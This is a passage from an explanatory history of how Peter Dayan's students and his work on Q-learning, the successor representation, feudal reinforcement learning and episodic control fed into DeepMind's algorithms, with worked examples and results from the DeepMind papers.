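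Dayan's training can also reach DeepMind indirectly, through people taught by researchers he trained. Yael Niv's entry on Neurotree, an online family tree of scientists, lists Stephanie Chan among Niv's graduate students and gives Chan's present affiliation as Google DeepMind. With Niv, Chan studied how the brain represents probabilities over hidden causes, a question close to Dayan's interests. Dayan deserves less credit for Chan's training than for that of his own students.

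Not all of Dayan's machine-learning students went to DeepMind. Sham Kakade finished a doctorate with him in 2003 on how much experience a reinforcement learner needs, and became a leading theorist of reinforcement learning. He has worked at universities and at Microsoft Research.

### The machine-learning side of the unit

Some people from the Gatsby Unit reached Google DeepMind without having trained under Dayan. Zoubin Ghahramani, an expert on probabilistic machine learning and one of the unit's founding faculty, got there independently of him. Ghahramani left the unit for a professorship at Cambridge and later worked at Uber, where Dayan worked under him. He joined Google Brain in 2020, took over its leadership in 2021, and became part of Google DeepMind when Google merged Brain with DeepMind in 2023.

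Yee Whye Teh, who took his doctorate in Toronto under Geoffrey Hinton, joined the unit's faculty in 2007. He moved to Oxford in 2012 and later combined his professorship there with research at DeepMind. At least two of his doctoral students at the unit, Charles Blundell and Balaji Lakshminarayanan, also went to DeepMind. Because they wrote their theses under Teh and in machine learning, their moves are evidence of the unit's influence rather than of Dayan's teaching.

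The separation isn't perfect. Dayan was director when Teh arrived, and presumably had a say in hiring him. Students on the machine-learning side shared a small building with the neuroscientists, and if their first year was like today's, they also took courses in theoretical neuroscience. An engineer could easily have picked up an interest in the brain that way without working for Dayan.

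## Dayan's ideas in DeepMind's algorithms

DeepMind's engineers could take Dayan's ideas from his papers without knowing him. At least four of those papers led to later work at the company, but only the one on episodic control dates from his years at the Gatsby Unit.

| Idea | Dayan's paper | Where he worked | DeepMind's version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning (the proof) | 1992 | Edinburgh | 2013 |
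| Successor representation | 1993 | Salk Institute | 2016 |
| Feudal reinforcement learning | 1993 | Salk Institute | 2017 |
| Episodic control | 2007 | Gatsby Unit | 2016 |

### Q-learning and the Atari program

Q-learning stores a value for each action in each situation. This Q-value is the total future reward expected from taking the action and then acting as well as possible. A learner with the right Q-values needs no map, because it can just take the action with the highest one. After each step, it updates the Q-value of the action it took:

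new Q-value = old Q-value + learning rate × (reward + γ × highest Q-value in the next situation − old Q-value)

Q-learning applies the temporal-difference update to actions instead of positions. Suppose a rat turns left at a junction and reaches a spot with two possible actions, worth 0.8 and 0.3. The rule uses the 0.8 to update the Q-value of turning left, even if the rat takes the worse action next, so the rat can experiment without distorting its estimate.

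Christopher Watkins invented the method in his 1989 Cambridge thesis, where he also outlined a proof that it works. Watkins and Dayan (1992), in *Q-Learning*, gave the proof in detail. They showed that the Q-values converge on the correct ones with probability 1 if:

- the world has a finite number of situations, and what happens next depends only on the present situation and the action;
- the learner keeps a separate table entry for every action in every situation;
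- it tries every action in every situation infinitely often;
- rewards stay within fixed limits, and later rewards count for less;
- the learning rates for each entry add up to infinity, but their squares don't.

Learning rates of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on meet the last condition. A constant rate of 0.1 doesn't, because the Q-values would keep jumping with every lucky or unlucky result.

The proof uses an imaginary card game. Watkins and Dayan write each step the learner has taken on a card and stack the cards with the latest on top. To take an action in the game, a player looks down through the deck for a card recording that action in the same situation, then flips a coin whose chance of heads is the learning rate from that step. On heads, the player collects the reward on the card, moves to the next situation written there and carries on with the cards below. On tails, the player keeps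 looking. A player who reaches the bottom of the deck gets the learner's initial Q-value. The learner's current Q-values are exactly the right ones for this game. As the deck grows, the game becomes more and more like the real world, so the Q-values approach the right ones for the real world.

In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) used Q-learning to play seven video games from screen pixels. No table could hold an entry for every possible screen, so they trained a neural network to estimate the Q-values from the last four frames. A network can estimate values for screens it was not trained on, but adjusting it for one screen also changes its estimates for others, so the proof that Q-learning converges does not cover the program. Watkins had already shown that Q-learning may not converge without a table, and Mnih and colleagues acknowledged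 that their method had no theoretical guarantee.

Mnih and colleagues made their program work by using experience replay. The program stored its last million frames and trained on random samples of them, so that it didn't learn only from a run of nearly identical screens. Q-learning suits this because it can learn from actions that an earlier version of the program chose. Watkins and Dayan had pointed out that a learner with a memory could use each step more than once, but Mnih and colleagues credited replay to Long-Ji Lin's work on robots.

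The program averaged 168 points on Breakout, against 31 for an expert human, and also beat the human at Pong and Enduro. It did badly at games that require longer strategies, scoring 1,705 on Seaquest against the human's 28,010. In 2015 the team published a version in *Nature* that played 49 games. According to Google Research's *From Pixels to Actions*, its performance dropped severely without experience replay.

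"Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning" (2013) cites Watkins and Dayan as its source for Q-learning. Watkins invented the algorithm, and Dayan helped him prove that it converges, but the proof doesn't cover DeepMind's program.

### The successor representation

Dayan invented the successor representation, a table of how often each situation is expected to follow from the present one, with later visits counted for less. It separates where the learner is likely to go from how good it is to be there, whereas an ordinary value combines the two. In *Improving Generalization for Temporal Difference Learning*, Dayan (1993) showed that temporal-difference learning can build this table and tried it on a navigation task.

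Take a rat that always walks from A to B to C and then stops. With a discount of 0.9, the rows of its table are:

| From | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0.9 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The rat can learn each row from the next one. The row for A is one visit to A plus 0.9 times the row for B, just as an ordinary value is the present reward plus the discounted next value. To get the value of a position, the rat multiplies each expected visit by the reward there and adds up the results:

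value = sum over situations of (expected discounted visits × reward there)

If C has a reward of 10, A has a value of 0.81 × 10 = 8.1. If someone halves the reward, A's value drops to 4.05 as soon as the rat knows about the change, and the rat doesn't have to relearn anything in the table. A rat that stored only values would have to relearn them.

The table doesn't adapt so easily when the route changes. If someone opens a door from A straight to C and the rat starts using it, the row for A should become 1, 0, 0.9, but the rat has to learn this from experience. The successor representation is therefore a compromise between stored values and a full map.

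In *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016) made the idea practical for worlds with too many situations to list. Their program predicts features of what will happen, such as how many objects of each kind it will pick up, rather than how often it will visit each place. It then multiplies each prediction by what that feature is currently worth.

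They also added a way to combine old skills. Suppose a program has learned two routines: one collects 3 red objects and 1 blue, and the other collects 1 red and 4 blue. If red objects are worth 1 and blue ones −1, the routines are worth 2 and −3. If the colours swap values, the routines are worth −2 and 3. At every step the program estimates what each action would be worth if it followed each old routine afterwards, and takes the action with the highest estimate. Barreto and colleagues proved that this method does at least as well as the best old routine, apart from a penalty for errors in the estimates.

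They tested the program in four simulated rooms, where the values of three kinds of objects changed every 20,000 steps. Across 250 such tasks, its average return was more than double that of a method that reused old solutions. That method's return was about double that of ordinary Q-learning, so the new program's return was roughly four times Q-learning's. In another test, a simulated arm that practised reaching four targets also got better at reaching eight others, although the researchers had built the distances to all twelve into its features.

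The paper cites Dayan's work throughout, presents successor features as a generalisation of it, and thanks Dayan for comments.

### Managers and workers

Rewards are hard to learn from when they come only after thousands of small moves. Dayan and Hinton tackled this with a hierarchy in *Feudal Reinforcement Learning* (1993). They divided a maze into quarters, divided each quarter again, and put a manager in charge of each region. A manager could order the level below to go north, south, east or west, or to search the region it was in, but only the lowest level moved through the maze.

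Managers rewarded the levels below them for following orders, even mistaken ones, and gave no reward for disobedience that happened to help. Dayan and Hinton called this reward hiding. It lets the lower levels learn to carry out orders before the system has found the goal. Each level had only the information it needed for its own choices. In a 32-by-32 maze, the system started more slowly than ordinary Q-learning but later learned much faster, and the same happened after the goal moved. Dayan and Hinton warned that they had made little effort to tune the systems, so the comparison is rough.

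Vezhnevets, Osindero and colleagues (2017), in *FeUdal Networks for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, built a version with one manager and one worker. Nobody had to divide up the game by hand, because the network learned its own internal description of the situation. The manager's goal was a direction in which that description should change over the next ten steps, and the worker's reward for following it depended on the angle between the goal and the actual change:

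goal reward = cosine of the angle

If the goal were to go north, a worker that went north would get a reward of 1, one that went north-east about 0.71, one that went east 0, and one that went south −1. The manager learned only from the game's score. When the score was better than expected, training shifted the manager's goals towards the direction in which the game situation had just changed.

DeepMind dropped strict reward hiding and gave the worker the game's reward as well as the goal reward. Vezhnevets and colleagues found that this worked better than giving it the goal reward alone.

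"FeUdal Networks for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning" credits Dayan and Hinton's feudal reinforcement learning proposal as its inspiration in the abstract. The main test was Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player must get past lethal traps to reach the first reward. A network of about the same size without the hierarchy took more than 300 million steps to solve the first room, for a score of 400, and then made no progress until about 900 million. The feudal network solved the room in under 200 million steps and went on to score up to 2,600. The hierarchy did not help in games that reward quick reactions, and the simpler network did better at Breakout.

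### Episodic control

Episodic control means choosing an action by recalling what worked best in similar past situations. In their 2007 paper *Hippocampal Contributions to Control*, Lengyel and Dayan proposed it as a third system, alongside the planning and habit systems in Dayan's 2005 paper with Daw and Niv. They suggested that it relied on the hippocampus. Dayan was at the Gatsby Unit, and the Gatsby Charitable Foundation helped fund the research.

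In the 2005 paper, the planner controlled behavior early in training, but Lengyel and Dayan argued that very early on even the planner does badly. After only a few trials, all the actions seem about equally good, so a small error in the planner's calculations can change which one ranks highest. The habit system has learned almost nothing by then. If one sequence of actions has worked well, the animal may do best to repeat it.

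Lengyel and Dayan tested this in simulations of random decision trees, where each choice led to further choices and finally to a reward. Episodic control beat an error-prone planner at first, and its lead lasted longer when the trees had more branches. But it improved little with further experience, and the planner overtook it. The length of the lead also depended on how much error they gave the planner, which they acknowledged was arbitrary.

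Blundell, Uria and colleagues (2016), in *Model-Free Episodic Control*, turned the idea into a program for video games. Hassabis was one of the authors. Their program keeps a table of the best total reward it has ever obtained after taking each action in each situation:

new entry = the larger of (old entry, total reward obtained this time)

In an unfamiliar situation, the program averages the entries for the most similar situations it remembers, using 11 in Atari games and 50 in three-dimensional games. This averaging was the main addition to Lengyel and Dayan's work, because their simulated learner could repeat a sequence only from a situation it had already encountered.

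In one three-dimensional game, the player had to collect apples and avoid lemons. The episodic program needed fewer than 3 million frames to match a score that took A3C, then one of DeepMind's best methods, over 40 million. On a harder maze, the episodic program's average score rose above zero after 20 to 30 million frames, while A3C's never did. But other methods eventually overtook the episodic program on several games, much as Lengyel and Dayan's simulations would suggest.

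The rule also has a weakness, which Blundell and colleagues acknowledged. Entries can never go down, so if a gamble pays 10 once and nothing on the next hundred tries, its entry stays at 10. This does little harm in games where the same action always has the same result, but the rule would work very badly in games of chance, such as slot machines.

The DeepMind paper credits Lengyel and Dayan with introducing episodic control and thanks Dayan for discussions. Blundell provides a second link to the Gatsby Unit, where he had taken his doctorate under Teh.

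### Do the algorithms depend on Dayan?

One way to tell whether a DeepMind algorithm depends on Dayan's ideas, or whether its paper only cites them, is to ask what would be left of the algorithm without them.

The Atari program would run the same without the 1992 proof. The proof may have made people more willing to trust Q-learning, but researchers were already using the method by then, and other mathematicians published their own proofs in 1994. Successor features, by contrast, are a more general form of Dayan's table. Without them, Barreto and colleagues could still have combined old routines, but their program would have had to recalculate the value of every routine for each new task, which would have defeated the purpose.

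Vezhnevets and colleagues ran a test like this. They kept the same network but removed the reward for following goals and trained the manager through the worker's actions, so that its goals no longer had a meaning of their own. This version did much worse. The episodic program depends on its source even more directly, because it could not exist without the rule of repeating the best past result.

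But DeepMind might have come up with some of these ideas without Dayan. Barreto and colleagues note that the mathematical step behind successor features had appeared elsewhere under other names. Hassabis had studied the hippocampus for his doctorate and could have thought of using its fast memory for control. In these cases, Dayan gave DeepMind a theory that had been worked out years before the company needed it.

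### From DeepMind back to the brain

Ideas have also gone from DeepMind to neuroscience. In 2017 its researchers improved their Atari programs by having them predict the whole range of possible rewards instead of just the average. Dabney, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues then looked for the same thing in the brain, using recordings from mice that received rewards of varying size (*A distributional code for value in dopamine-based reinforcement learning*, *Nature*, 2020). The 1997 dopamine proposal, in its simplest form, implies that all dopamine neurons compare a reward with the same expectation, but some neurons behaved as if they expected a large reward and others as if they expected a small one. This can happen if neurons learn at different rates from good and bad surprises. Suppose a reward is equally likely to be 0 or 10. A neuron that learns three times as fast from good surprises comes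 to expect 7.5, and one with the opposite bias comes to expect 2.5. Together, such neurons carry information about the spread of rewards, which the researchers could partly reconstruct from the recorded firing. Hassabis co-wrote the study, which refined a theory that Dayan had helped to create.

### Did neuroscience guide AI?

*Neuroscience-Inspired Artificial Intelligence* (Hassabis, Kumaran and colleagues, 2017) argued that neuroscience helps AI in two ways. It suggests new algorithms, and it can show that an existing algorithm is worth pursuing, because an algorithm found in the brain can be part of a general intelligence. The paper gave experience replay as an example of the first. The hippocampus replays recent experiences during rest, and in one theory this helps other parts of the brain learn from them gradually.

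The published record is less clear about where the idea of replay came from. The 2013 Atari paper credits Lin's work on robots and doesn't mention the brain. The 2015 version, co-written by Hassabis and Kumaran, calls replay biologically inspired. The team may have had the hippocampus in mind from the start and left it out of a short paper, or may have noticed the resemblance later. Hassabis also had a reason to stress the link to the brain, since he had founded a company on the idea that neuroscience would help to build AI.

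Richard Sutton gave the best-known case for scale in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). He argued that over seventy years of AI research, general methods that use growing computing power, chiefly search and learning, had repeatedly beaten systems built around human ideas of how thinking works. He pointed to chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Researchers who built in their own knowledge usually did better at first, but fell behind as computers got faster.

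The episodic program fits this pattern because it learned quickly but then lost to more general methods that had more experience. The original Atari program also fits, because it relied on one network design and a great deal of play, with almost no knowledge of any particular game.

But Sutton's argument is about building human knowledge into machines, and it doesn't rule out borrowing a general learning rule from the study of animals, as Sutton himself had done with temporal-difference learning. Neuroscience and psychology seem to have helped most by suggesting simple rules that improve with more computing power. They have been less useful as a source of detailed designs.

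### Which ideas are still in use

Q-learning has been the most widely used of the four ideas. *Learning to Play* (2026), a text on reinforcement learning and games, treats the Atari program as a major step and follows its successors to DeepMind's Agent57, a 2020 program that succeeded at 57 games. Agent57 still estimated Q-values with a neural network. It also had an episodic memory, but used it to reward itself for reaching unfamiliar situations, not to recall what had worked before.

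The leading AI systems are now language models, and the published methods for training them mostly don't use Q-learning. The Chinese company DeepSeek described one such method in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The model writes several answers to a question, the training system scores them, and the model becomes more likely to write answers like those that scored above the group's average. Unlike Q-learning, this method doesn't estimate the value of each possible action. Other leading companies publish less about their training, so some of them may use Q-learning without outsiders knowing.

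The other three ideas are now used mainly in research. Engineers study successor features as a way to reuse skills and explore new environments, and some neuroscientists think the hippocampus stores something like Dayan's table. Feudal learning still appears in work on robots and software agents. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning in Multi-Goal Spatial Navigation with Autonomous Mobile Robots* (2025) describes both Dayan and Hinton's hierarchy and DeepMind's two-level version, and *Towards General Computer Control with Hierarchical Agents and Multi-Level Action Spaces* (2025) cites DeepMind's version. Many language models now look up stored text before they answer, which resembles episodic control, but they search for relevant information rather than for the action that once earned the most reward.
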